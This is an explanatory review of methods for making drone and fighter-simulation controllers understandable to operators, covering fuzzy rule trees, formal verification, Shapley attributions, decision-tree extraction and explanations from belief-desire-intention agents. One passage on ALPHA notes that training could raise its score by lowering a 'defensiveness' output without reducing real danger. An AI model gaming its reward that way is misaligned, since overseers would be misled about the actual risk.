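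Lee was one of the paper's six authors and had helped Psibernetix develop ALPHA's tactics, so he was not an independent tester. Ernest was the company's chief executive, and another author, David Carroll, was its programming lead. Two more authors worked for the Air Force Research Laboratory, and Cohen was a professor at the University of Cincinnati. The team later claimed that ALPHA had beaten 12 different pilots. The claim appeared in *Improving the safety of unmanned aerial systems* (2022), a Research Outreach feature published with the team's approval.

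Speed may partly explain ALPHA's success. ALPHA could reconsider the plans of all four aircraft every 6.5 milliseconds, while a person flying against it had to manage two aircraft. The simple interface the company built for such contests gave people "a modest, but reasonable, amount of control". A win under these conditions doesn't show that ALPHA's rules contained better tactics than Lee's.

### How readable these controllers are

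A controller with more rules takes an engineer longer to check, and more conditions in each rule give a reader more to keep in mind at once. For an operator during a flight, overlap, the number of rules that apply at the same moment, may matter most because it limits how much of a decision one rule on the screen can explain.

LETHA's system for timing the laser has four inputs. If each reading can match two neighbouring words, up to 16 rules (2^4) can apply at once. When every reading is halfway between two words, all 16 contribute equally, so a screen showing only one explains a sixteenth of the decision. Across the three systems that respond to an attack, up to 28 rules could apply (4 + 8 + 16). With a single table of the same nine inputs, up to 512 could apply, so the tree reduces the number of rules that apply at once as well as the total number of rules.

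| | Toledo explanation model | LETHA | ALPHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules** | 6 | 411 learned rules | Not published |
| **Conditions per rule** | Normally 7 | 2 to 4 | 2 in a published example |
| **Rules that can apply at once** | Up to 6 | Up to 16 in one small system | Not published |

LETHA has far more rules than the Toledo model, but each one is shorter and has a conclusion in words. An engineer could read all 411 in an afternoon but would need much longer to work out how they interact.

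ALPHA used more than 150 inputs on the published mission. A tree that combined 150 inputs into one output, using two-input systems with three words per input, would need 149 systems and 1,341 rules. ALPHA's actual number of rules could be much higher or lower, because it has several outputs and may process some inputs without fuzzy rules. Its training also adjusted thresholds and formations, which a display of rules would not show.

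The individual rules can be very clear. Ernest and Cohen give an example in which the aircraft fires if its launch computer's confidence is moderate and its accuracy on the mission so far is very high. But a tactic may depend on several aircraft. In one engagement, a red aircraft fired a missile that was not expected to hit, to make the blue side turn. A second red aircraft then fired even though its launch computer reported that the enemy could easily evade. The computer's estimate did not account for the first missile having cut off the best escape route. An operator who saw only the second aircraft's readings and firing rule might well have vetoed the shot.

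Some of ALPHA's intermediate quantities have a plain meaning. One branch combines distance and altitude into an "effective range", then combines that with the threat's direction and turning rate into a "defensiveness" between 0% and 100%. An operator could take 90% to mean that the aircraft is in serious danger. But training also subtracted defensiveness from the score, to discourage overly risky victories. If this penalty was calculated with the same branch that training was adjusting, the algorithm could raise the score by lowering the branch's output without reducing the danger. Designers can prevent this by calculating the penalty with a fixed copy of the branch.

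Ernest, Arnett and Phillips suggest explaining a decision with the word that best fits each input. For example, the explanation might be that the system strongly favours a target because its health is very low and nobody else is attacking it. Such an explanation is short and comes from the controller itself, but it leaves out the other rules that applied. They also acknowledge that fuzzy logic does not automatically make a system explainable, and that designers have to aim for explainability when they build it.

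### Checking the rules for every input

An engineer who approves each rule on its own can still miss a dangerous combination of rules. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system always meets a stated requirement, called a specification. Conventional methods for verifying controllers are hard to apply to fuzzy ones, partly because small input changes can have very uneven effects. Arnett, Cook and colleagues wrote in *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach* that the field had no accepted way to verify fuzzy controllers at the time.

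A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is software that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together. Suppose engineers want to prove that the search drone never receives a command to descend when it is below 40 metres. They translate its rules and membership functions into equations, then add the condition they want to rule out, a command to descend at a height below 40 metres. If the solver finds inputs that satisfy all of these conditions, it has found a counterexample. If it proves that no such inputs exist, the specification holds for every possible input. Even a million simulated flights could not prove this, because they might miss a combination of inputs that violates the specification.

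Arnett, Ernest and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Genetic Fuzzy System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation*, applied formal verification to a simulated drone that collects targets inside a flight corridor. Five sensors measure the distance to the corridor's walls, and a genetic algorithm trained the fuzzy tree that steers the drone. The researchers checked four specifications:

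- At its minimum or maximum speed, the drone never receives a command beyond its capabilities.
- It avoids a turn when the reading from its front sensor is shorter than the space for turning.
- It turns away from a wall when a side sensor measures less than 50 metres.
- It keeps flying level when it is in the middle of a straight corridor.

The trained controller violated several of them. According to Research Outreach, the check also showed which behaviours had no violations, and the team left the faults for future research. The article doesn't name the tool, give a counterexample or describe a repair.

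A drone could leave the corridor even if its controller met all four specifications. The specifications mostly restrict the commands the drone receives, but its path also depends on how quickly it can turn. Suppose a drone approaches a wall at 45 degrees and begins a turn with a radius of 200 metres when it is 50 metres away. It moves another 59 metres towards the wall before flying parallel to it, so it crosses the boundary even though it obeyed the rule. To prove that the drone stays inside, engineers would have to add models of its motion and the wind to the equations.

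In the StarCraft II study, one specification required an aircraft that heals soldiers to give very low priority, below 0.25, to any soldier in very good health and not under attack. JKind, a tool that checks models against specifications, found a case in which a soldier in perfect health received a priority of 0.3. One rule gave such soldiers "low" priority instead of "very low", so the researchers changed the rule's conclusion.

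Another fault was harder to trace because it involved the three systems that control the tank. The specification forbade certain shots that would hurt a wounded friendly soldier unless the shots did very high damage to the enemy. JKind found a forbidden shot with a score of 0.55, just above the 0.5 at which the tank fires. The researchers fixed the fault by lowering the numbers that the words stand for in the system that rates a shot's safety. This change matters to anyone who has already learned what "safe" means on the screen.

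The trained controller failed three of the four specifications at first. The researchers repaired each failure by hand and verified the result, although one repair made the controller worse at its task. The fourth specification banned any shot that would hurt a friendly soldier. In a test battle, the tank held its fire to obey this specification, and its side lost. A formal proof shows that a controller meets a specification, but people still have to judge whether the specification is good. All three authors worked for Thales Avionics, which sells the fuzzy-logic and training software they used.

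### Clearance rules for take-off

Some rules could come from aviation regulations instead of a genetic algorithm. Henry, Tsai and Cohen (2026), in *Optimal Take-off under Fuzzy Clearances*, tried this in a proof of concept for a drone that must avoid birds and other aircraft as it climbs. An optimiser plans the flight by searching for the best path. A fuzzy layer determines how much space to leave around each obstacle, how urgent it is, and whether the optimiser should account for it in a new path.

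The fuzzy layer has 25 rules, with only two conditions each. One rule requires a clearance of 5,556 metres (three nautical miles) from any other aircraft, a figure an engineer can trace to European air traffic rules. The clearance around birds is two and a half times the size of the bird or flock, plus 100 to 300 metres. Henry and colleagues cite US guidance on bird radar for this formula, but that guidance concerns what a radar can detect, and the formula appears to be their own judgement. They cite no regulation for any of the 21 rules on urgency and replanning.

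The four urgency rules for obstacles at a medium distance look questionable because they add half the distance to the urgency. Taken alone, each rule gives a more distant obstacle a slightly higher urgency than a nearer one approaching at the same speed. A reader can find this fault in the formulas, but another is much harder to see. The researchers report that the replanning output sometimes falls when it should rise. None of the nine replanning rules has this fault by itself, so it presumably comes from the way their membership functions overlap. The researchers plan to correct it by optimising the membership functions, possibly with a genetic algorithm.

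The optimiser produced a path in two to three seconds on an ordinary computing setup, which suggests that a drone might be able to replan during flight. But the penalty for flying too close to an obstacle stayed at zero in every simulation, so the obstacles had no effect on the path, even when the researchers moved them. Henry and colleagues blame an incompatibility between the latest versions of two software packages, but they have not yet tested this with older versions. The cause could also be an error in how they connected the fuzzy layer to the optimiser.

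The study therefore provides no evidence that the clearance rules keep a drone away from obstacles. It also used a highly simplified aircraft, assumed a perfect radar, and did not compare the system with other ways of avoiding collisions. According to the researchers, the fuzzy layer worked as intended. A screen connected to that layer could have accurately shown the operator that a rule had called for a new path around another aircraft, even though the drone continued on its old one.

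## Extracting rules from a trained neural-network controller

Engineers can read a genetic fuzzy tree as soon as training ends because it consists of rules. A neural network instead calculates each command from thousands of numbers adjusted during training, and no single number stands for a condition such as "an obstacle is near". Researchers still use neural networks for obstacle avoidance because a network can turn a camera image directly into a command. Engineers have to derive rules for such a controller from its behavior.

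### A drone that learned to avoid obstacles

He, Aouf and Song (2020), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, trained a network to fly a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) to a goal through unfamiliar terrain without a map. Ten times a second, the network receives a depth image, in which each pixel gives a distance, and six numbers that describe the drone's motion and the goal's position. From these it calculates a forward speed, a climbing speed and a turning speed.

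The network learned by trial and error with rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. In a simulator, the drone took off from the middle of a 200-metre square scattered with stones and had to reach a goal 70 metres away. It earned 10 points for arriving and a little for getting closer to the goal, and lost some for coming within 5 metres of a stone. Coming within 1 metre counted as a crash. After about 1,000 attempts, which took seven hours, the drone reached the goal without a collision about 75% of the time.

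For outdoor tests, the researchers retrained the network in a second simulator with trees as obstacles, and it again succeeded about 75% of the time. They fixed the height at 5 metres and limited the speed to 1 metre a second. The real drone then flew around a large tree to a goal about 35 metres behind it. Its commands oscillated more than in simulation, which He and colleagues attribute to differences between the simulator and the real world. A conventional planner also got the drone around the tree, but on the same small computer it could run only 10 times a second, compared with 60 for the network.

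### What the attributions leave out

He and colleagues explained the network's commands with feature attributions based on Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the network's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the actual command and the command for a reference input. The reference is a drone that has just taken off, with no obstacles in view and the goal 70 metres straight ahead.

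The Shapley value of input $i$ is the change in the command when that input takes its actual value, averaged over every order in which the inputs could do so:

$$\Phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the full set of inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $f(S)$ is the command when only the inputs in $S$ have their actual values. The number of groups doubles with each extra input, so the researchers used a fast approximation.

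The operator would see a heat map and a short text. At one point in a simulated flight, the text was "slow down, climb and turn right", and the heat map highlighted the edge of a stone. An operator could reasonably conclude that the drone was avoiding the stone.

The text can also mislead, because it describes each command relative to the reference command, which was to fly forward at 3.71 metres a second while turning right at about 4 degrees a second. Just after takeoff on the same flight, the text included "slow down". The network had commanded a speed below 3.71 metres a second, but that could still have been faster than the drone was moving. A command to fly straight could also appear as "turn left" if the software doesn't ignore a difference of about 4 degrees a second.

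Even a perfectly worded attribution doesn't show how the inputs interact. Suppose two networks both command 1.9 metres a second when an obstacle is ahead and the goal is to one side.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed with neither** | 3.7 m/s | 3.7 m/s |
| **Speed with only the obstacle** | 2.2 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| **Speed with only the goal to one side** | 3.4 m/s | 3.7 m/s |
| **Speed with both** | 1.9 m/s | 1.9 m/s |
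| **Shapley value of the obstacle** | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| **Shapley value of the goal's direction** | −0.3 | −0.3 |

In network B, the obstacle lowers the speed by 1.2 if it comes first and by 1.8 if the goal's direction comes first, an average of 1.5. Network A gives the same average, so the operator would see identical explanations. But A always slows down when the goal is off to one side, while B does so only if there is also an obstacle. Rules would show this difference. They would also give the distance at which an obstacle starts to affect the speed, so the operator could predict when the drone would speed up again.

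He and colleagues acknowledge that attributions don't explain how the network combines its inputs, and that some of their explanations made no sense. Their published explanations also come from the first network, in simulation, not from the retrained one that flew around the tree.

### Fitting a decision tree to the network

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. The answers along each route from the top of the tree to an action form an if-then rule, such as "if the nearest obstacle is within 4 metres and there is more space on the right, then turn right".

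A surrogate tree fitted to a plain record of the network's decisions treats every mistake as equally bad, and it has no examples of situations that the network always avoided. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address both problems with an algorithm called VIPER. It works as follows:

1. Run the network in a simulator and record each state (the readings at one moment) with the action the network chose.
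2. Give each state a weight according to how much a wrong action there could cost.
3. Draw a new set of examples from the record, choosing states with a high weight more often, and fit a decision tree to it.
4. Let the tree control the simulated drone. Record the states it reaches, along with the action the network would have chosen in each, and add them to the record.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and keep the tree that performs best.

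The weight of a state $s$ is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total future reward if the network stays in control, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if the drone takes action $a$ once and the network then takes over. Suppose that in open air the network can expect 100 points and the worst single action would reduce this to 98. The state has a weight of 2. Three metres from a tree trunk, the worst action might cause a crash and reduce 100 points to 0, so the weight is 100. The algorithm is then 50 times as likely to draw the state near the trunk.

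The fourth step matters because a decision tree never copies a network perfectly. If the network always passes trunks at 3 metres, the first record contains no example of what to do at 1 metre. A small error by the decision tree could bring the UAV that close, and the tree would then have to act without relevant examples. Once the network has labelled those states, the next tree can learn from them.

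Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the video game Pong. Their tree matched the network's perfect score of 21 with 769 nodes, counting both questions and actions. A similar algorithm without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. The difference was proportionally greater for a score of 20, which took 127 nodes with VIPER and 3,459 with the other algorithm.

A tree with 769 nodes has 385 routes, each of which is a rule, and that is far too many for an operator to learn. In other tasks, one question and two actions were enough to balance a pole on a moving cart, while a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes to earn about 96% of the network's reward. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees could be smaller and perform equally well, and *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes how to shorten extracted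 trees by repeatedly cutting branches.

### Where the disagreements fall

An extracted tree with 99% fidelity disagrees with the network on 1% of decisions. At ten decisions a second, a ten-minute flight has 6,000 decisions, so the two would disagree on 60 of them.

Disagreements scattered over open ground last a tenth of a second each and probably make no difference. If they come one after another, they last six seconds, long enough for a drone to cover 6 metres at 1 metre a second or 42 metres at 7 metres a second. An operator could read "fly straight" on the screen for those six seconds while the drone turns the whole time.

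Disagreements may well cluster near obstacles, where a small change in the readings can call for a different action. Suppose the drone makes 120 of its 6,000 decisions within 5 metres of an obstacle, and all 60 disagreements occur there. The tree's fidelity is then 99% overall but only 50% near obstacles, where the operator is most likely to need the explanation.

Bastani and colleagues use an artificial example to show that counting disagreements with the best controller can be a misleading way to judge an imitator. The best controller earns 300 points over 300 steps. One imitator makes the same choice in every state except the one where it had to turn to collect the reward, so it earns nothing. Another chooses differently in almost every state but reaches a second reward and earns more than 299 points.

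A tree's flying performance and its fidelity to the network are separate qualities, and *MoËT* (2019), which extracts sets of trees from networks, measures both. The operator needs high fidelity when the network flies the drone and the tree only explains its decisions, but fidelity hardly matters when the tree itself flies the drone, as long as it flies well.

VIPER selects its trees for performance, trains them on many states from their own flights, and gives extra weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward. Engineers who want to use a VIPER tree as an explanation should therefore measure its fidelity on new flights flown by the network, with a separate figure for moments near obstacles. They also have to decide how close the tree's command must be to the network's to count as agreement. The network built by He and colleagues can command any forward speed within its range,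 so a tree that offers a few fixed speeds will almost never match it exactly. The tree's measured fidelity will be higher if the allowed difference is 0.5 metres a second than if it is 0.1.

### Learning a tree without a network

Engineers can avoid the fidelity problem by training a tree to control the drone from the start. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) begins with a tree that has no questions and treats every state alike. The algorithm adds a question only when the estimated increase in total reward exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls slowly during training and returns to its starting value after each new question, so the tree stays small.

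In tests on a simulated robot that moves around obstacles to a goal on a flat surface, the method produced trees with about a tenth as many nodes as an earlier method, and the robot earned more reward. However, the algorithm can't revise a question after adding it to the tree, so a poor early choice stays there.

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by fitting a new tree in each round. Their algorithm, DTPO, runs the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimates which actions turned out better than expected. It then fits a new tree that makes those actions more likely, and keeps it if it improves on the old one by the algorithm's own measure. A neural network helps with the estimates during training but is not part of the finished controller.

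Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 simulated tasks and limited both to trees with 16 rules. Neither method was always better. On a pole-balancing task, DTPO's trees scored 494 on average and VIPER's 367. The networks that VIPER copied had averaged only 306, so it had poor examples to learn from. On a pendulum swing-up task, VIPER scored −207 and DTPO −628, while the best networks scored about −150. On four of the 17 tasks, a tree did better than the neural networks.

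Engineers who want to keep an existing network can't use these methods, because a separately trained tree may control the aircraft quite differently. They can instead extract a tree from the network or build rules from attributions. To build rules, they average the attributions over many flights to find the inputs that matter most. They then describe those inputs with fuzzy words, such as "near" and "far", and search the flight record for combinations of words that usually occur with the same action.

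Each rule has a confidence and a support. Confidence is how often the network took the rule's action when its conditions held, and support is the share of all decisions in which the conditions and the action occurred together. Suppose an obstacle is near on the left in 300 of 6,000 decisions, and the network turns right in 291 of them. If "near" is treated as either true or false, the rule "if an obstacle is near on the left, then turn right" has a confidence of 97% and a support of just under 5%.

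Designers can limit such rules to two or three conditions, which makes each rule easier to read than a path through a deep tree. But the rules don't form a complete controller, because two can apply at once and lead to opposite actions, and sometimes none may apply. Rare events can also be missed, as they can in the Toledo model's clustering. If designers require a support of at least 0.1%, an emergency turn that accounts for five of the 6,000 decisions gets no rule.

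### Whether a readable model should fly the drone

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user usually can't tell which. She also argues that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, a readable model is often just as accurate, so developers should look for one before settling for an opaque one.

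The evidence from control tasks partly supports her. Vos and Verwer found that small trees sometimes match or beat networks, but their tasks were simulated and many had only a few inputs. On a larger problem, *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) tested a readable controller with data from a Belgian offshore wind farm. It reduced the cost of imbalances between planned and delivered power by 82%, compared with 93% for the network it came from. An extracted decision tree did worse than the readable controller. Whether lower performance is acceptable depends on the task. An operator might accept a slower search in return for rules they can check, but not more frequent collisions.

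Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to camera images. A small depth image of 100 by 80 pixels has 8,000 inputs. A decision tree could test whether pixel 4,120 shows something closer than 6 metres, but the result would mean little to anyone. The same tree trunk would also fall on different pixels as soon as the drone turned slightly. Rudin's article describes image classifiers that are easier to understand because they compare parts of a picture with stored examples. These could help an operator see why the software classified a shape as a person, but not why the drone turned at 4 metres instead of 6.

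Bastani and colleagues avoided the difficulty in Pong by giving their tree seven numbers, including the ball's position and speed, although the network played from the screen image. They consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems because most formal checks need such a description anyway. On a drone, a second system would have to produce similar numbers from the camera image. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests this arrangement for self-driving cars, with a neural network to interpret the scene and a decision tree to plan the path.

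The rules would then be only as reliable as the network that supplies their inputs. If that network failed to detect a power line, the drone could correctly follow the rule "if there is no obstacle within 5 metres, then fly straight" and hit the line.

*Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (2026) describes a drone that avoids obstacles without a camera. Its learned controller uses so few distance readings that a decision tree could easily use them instead. In a real flight among four obstacles, the drone hit one in its sensors' blind spot. A readable controller with the same inputs would have had the same problem, because the obstacle did not appear in any of them.

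If engineers can find inputs that are both meaningful and reliable, they can use the extracted tree to fly the drone instead of the network. The screen would then show the rule that the drone was actually following. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* offers some evidence that this can work. It describes a network that was converted into a tree of limited depth and still succeeded at its task every time. The network was trained with TD3, the algorithm that He and colleagues used, but the task was not drone flight.

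A tree can also be much easier to check than a network. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the readings in Pong could change before the controller chose a different action. On a drone, this would show how much sensor error it takes to change a decision. Each check took less than 3 seconds for the tree. For a network, four checks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes, and a fifth had not finished after an hour.

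They also used a solver to look for mistakes in a 31-node tree that played a simplified version of Pong. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found that it could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen, a mistake the network did not make. The researchers added a question at the top of the tree to handle this case, and the solver then proved that the tree would never lose. Engineers therefore can't assume that a check on the tree or the network applies to the other, and a proof about the tree makes a flight safer only if the tree is flying the drone.

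An extracted tree may also control the drone less smoothly. If it commands a speed of 2 metres a second when an obstacle is within 5 metres and 4 metres a second otherwise, a sensor error of a few centimetres near the 5-metre threshold could make the command jump back and forth up to ten times a second. For one version of the pole-balancing task, Bastani and colleagues put formulas at the ends of the tree instead of fixed actions. This lets the command change gradually, but an operator can learn very little from the formulas, as with the Toledo model's rules.

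Meanwhile, neural networks have become better at flying drones. The learned controller in *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) succeeded in at least about 94% of its simulated flights under most of the conditions tested, including speeds of up to 11 metres a second. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real drone averaged 7 metres a second over more than 35 metres of obstacles. A decision tree limited to 1 metre a second might suit a careful inspection but would be a poor substitute for a neural network on a mission that depends on speed.

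Rules can also be useful for defining the reward when a neural network flies the aircraft. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) tried this with simulated fast jets that had to follow another aircraft, chase one or approach a runway. Their method uses an evaluator's preferences between pairs of flights to build a tree that scores each moment of a flight. A network then learns to fly for the highest score. The trees were competitive with neural networks at providing rewards, although the preferences came from formulas rather than real pilots.

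LETHA's operators could read its rules but not the scoring used to select them. Bewley and colleagues' design instead makes the scoring readable, but not the controller's individual decisions. An operator could read that the jet loses points when it drops below a safe height, and so learn what the controller was trained to do, but not why the jet had just turned left.

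## Explanations from a drone's goals and beliefs

When programmers write a drone's goals into its software, an explanation can give the purpose of an action as well as the conditions for it. The usual design is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which is modelled on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan. Its beliefs are records about the world, which may be out of date or wrong. Its desires are the outcomes it could work towards, and its intentions are the ones it has committed to.

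A BDI agent chooses its actions from a library of plans. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), each plan has a trigger, a condition and a body, which together form a rule for what to do to reach a goal, given certain beliefs. A delivery drone might have a plan with a new order as its trigger, enough battery for the flight as its condition, and the flight and drop-off as its body. When an order arrives, the software looks for plans with that trigger and checks their conditions against its beliefs. It then picks a plan whose condition is met, and that plan becomes its intention.

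*Towards Explainability for a Civilian UAV Fleet Management using an Agent-based Approach* gives a snapshot of such a drone. It has one package for a townhouse and another for a school. Both places are 20 minutes away, the battery will last 22 minutes, and only the school has a charger. The drone's intention is to deliver the school's package. An operator could guess that this is because flying to the townhouse would leave it with two minutes of battery and nowhere to charge. But the snapshot lists only the beliefs and the choice, so the software has to find the rule that connects them before it can explain the choice.

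### Reading the answer off a goal tree

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, builds on a method that finds the connection in a goal-plan tree. The tree has a goal at the top. Below each goal are either the steps towards it or alternative ways to reach it, and the branches end in actions. An invented delivery drone might have this tree:

- Fulfil the order (choose one)
  - Deliver by drone, if the parcel weighs under 2 kg (do in order)
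    - Collect the parcel, which must be ready at the depot
    - Travel to the customer (choose one)
      - Fly straight there, if the battery is sufficient
      - Recharge on the way, if the charging pad is free (do in order)
        - Fly to the pad
        - Charge
        - Fly to the customer
    - Lower the parcel
  - Send a van, if one is available

Suppose the drone collected a parcel even though a van was available when the order arrived. A headwind then drains the drone's battery, and it turns towards the charging pad. When the operator asks why, the software starts at "fly to the pad" and works up the tree, collecting goals, beliefs and preferences to produce seven statements.

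| Statement | Where it comes from | Needed to explain "instead of flying straight there"? |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is to deliver by drone | A goal above the action | No |
| The goal is to recharge on the way | A goal above the action | Yes |
| The parcel was ready at the depot | The condition for an earlier action | No |
| The parcel weighs under 2 kg | The condition on a goal above the action | No |
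| The pad is free | The condition on a goal above the action | Yes |
| The battery is too low to fly straight there | An option whose condition failed | Yes |
| Drone delivery is preferable to a van | An available option not taken | No |

The software leaves out the two goals that only offer a choice ("fulfil the order" and "travel to the customer") because the option the drone took is more informative.

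The statement about the van is weaker than the others because the method infers a preference whenever the program passes over an available option, even if the program picked at random. Designers can add the effects of each option, such as its cost, so that the answer gives a reason for the preference.

The answer also has to use the beliefs the drone held when it turned. According to *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), BDI agents typically keep a log of their past beliefs, goals and actions, and the software selects an explanation from this log on request. Without a log, an operator who asked after the drone had recharged might read that its battery was full.

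### Why this and not that

Seven statements are a lot to read about one turn. If the operator asks "why did you fly to the pad instead of straight to the customer?", the software can omit everything the two options have in common. Both deliver the same parcel by drone, so it can leave out the depot, the parcel's weight and the van. It can then answer "the battery is too low to fly straight there, the pad is free, and the goal is to recharge on the way".

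If the operator just asks "why?", the software has to work out which alternatives they might have in mind. Winikoff's method considers only the alternatives to the action that were available at the same choice, and combines the answers for all of them. Here, the only one is flying straight to the customer. Sending a van instead of the drone doesn't count, because that choice was made before the drone collected the parcel.

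Winikoff compared full and contrastive answers on 1,000 randomly generated trees with at least 20 nodes each. Once the full answer exceeded about ten statements, the typical contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length, so contrastive answers shortened longer explanations more. In a small example about a robot fetching coffee, the contrastive answer reduced six statements to two.

The shorter, contrastive answer relies on the operator accepting everything the drone did before the action they asked about. Suppose the software recorded a 3 kg parcel as weighing 1.8 kg, and the extra load drained the battery. The contrastive answer correctly reports a low battery but leaves out the incorrect weight. An operator who read the full answer might notice the error.

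### Filtering reports from a fleet

An operator watching ten drones can't question each one about every turn. Yazan Mualla and colleagues' 2019 proposal for a civilian fleet therefore puts an assistant program between the drones and the operator. Each drone reports its progress, decisions and problems to the assistant, which can pass on a summary. The operator can still open the full reports at any time.

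The researchers also proposed having people fill in a spreadsheet while watching the drones, to test whether filtered reports left them more time for other work. Their two later experiments used questionnaires instead.

In *Human-agent Explainability* (2020), Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues showed 27 technology students a simulation of drones delivering packages. Some packages were damaged or too heavy, and some drones ran low on battery. Eleven students saw no explanations, eight saw all of them, and eight saw only those above a fixed priority. A typical explanation was "Package 4 is damaged. I can't deliver it".

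The students who saw explanations rated their understanding at a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for those who saw none. The benefit of filtering the explanations was less clear. In the final scene, with ten drones and 16 packages, students who saw filtered explanations were less likely to find them too detailed. But they were also less likely to agree that watching once was enough to understand the simulation (a median of 3, compared with 4 for the unfiltered group), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers concluded that filtering improves understanding when there is too much detail, but their results show only that it made the detail seem less excessive.

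The larger experiment, which Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues (2021), in *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI*, ran online with 90 volunteers, used BDI agents. A drone in this design reports when its beliefs or intentions have changed enough. For beliefs, the software finds the set of changes

$$\Delta B = (B \setminus B_{\text{old}}) \cup (B_{\text{old}} \setminus B)$$

where $B$ is the current set of beliefs and $B_{\text{old}}$ the previous one. The result contains every belief that has appeared or disappeared, and the drone reports if their number exceeds a threshold. A count like this gives every belief the same weight. Several trivial changes could trigger a report, while the news that the only charging pad is occupied might not, unless it also changed the drone's intentions.

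Three groups of 30 people watched the same scenes. The first group saw explanations that had passed a fixed filter. The second saw explanations from an adaptive filter, which cuts or shortens messages depending on how many there are. The third also had the adaptive filter, but saw contrastive explanations when something unexpected happened. One such explanation was that a drone was heading for package 2 instead of package 1 because another drone had already delivered package 1. The final scene lasted 95 seconds and had ten drones, 27 packages and nine unexpected events.

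| Average answer | Fixed filter | Adaptive filter | Adaptive filter and contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own understanding (1 to 5)** | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| **Final scene had enough detail (1 to 5)** | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| **Ten drones were not overwhelming (1 to 5)** | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| **Estimated deliveries (30 in total)** | 15.0 | 20.1 | 24.1 |
| **Estimated problems (12 in total)** | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |

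The group with both the adaptive filter and contrastive explanations did clearly better than the fixed-filter group on all six questions about understanding that the researchers compared. The group with only the adaptive filter did better than the fixed-filter group on three of them. Adding contrastive explanations to the adaptive filter made no statistically significant difference on any of the six, so the experiment doesn't show that the explanations helped. Trust did not clearly differ between the groups.

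The estimates of deliveries and problems partly measure which messages people saw, so they are a less objective test than they seem. If the fixed filter removed a message about a damaged package, the viewer was less likely to count that problem. A better test would be to ask viewers why a particular drone had turned back, or what it would do next.

Neither experiment shows that seeing fewer explanations is enough to improve people's understanding. In the 2021 experiment, people with the fixed filter complained of too little detail and still found ten drones the most overwhelming. The results favour a filter that adapts to the situation over one with a fixed priority, but every group in that experiment had a filter, so it can't show whether unfiltered explanations would have done better still. The participants also had no control over the drones, so the experiments can't show whether filtering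 would help an operator decide when to intervene.

### Whether any explanation was better than none

Winikoff tested full and contrastive explanations on people recruited online and analysed 104 responses. Each person read six scenarios, three about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone, and received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Each scenario described the situation and what the machine did in a few sentences, so participants did not supervise an actual robot or drone.

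Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. The median was 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.0 for the pancake robot, and 3.67 compared with 3.17 for the drone. (A later passage in the paper swaps the two figures for full explanations, but the pattern is the same.)

The evidence on understanding is much weaker. People given contrastive explanations rated their understanding higher in only one scenario, about mixing pancake batter. With six separate tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about a quarter. People given contrastive explanations were also more confident that the robot had acted correctly in two pancake scenarios, but not in any of the drone scenarios.

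Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than giving no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who read none.

One of these scenarios closely resembles the invented delivery drone. The search-and-rescue drone had agreed to guide a responder, but its battery was low, so it moved towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that it moved instead of charging "because I was not at the charging station". Most readers were probably wondering why it wasn't guiding the responder. Because the software compared moving with charging, it left out the low battery, which was the reason they needed. Participants tended to prefer the full explanation in this case.

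Winikoff attributes a similar result in a pancake scenario to a badly chosen alternative, and suggests letting users name the alternative themselves. That is harder during a flight, because operators have so little time. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang designed their interface to show explanations without waiting for a question for the same reason. Software that offers a contrastive explanation unprompted has to infer what the operator expected.

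Apart from their length, the full explanations may also have lost trust because some readers thought the drone had confused its tasks. In the two remaining drone scenarios, the drone was delivering supplies, but the published full explanations also mention a task to guide the responder, which the contrastive explanations leave out.

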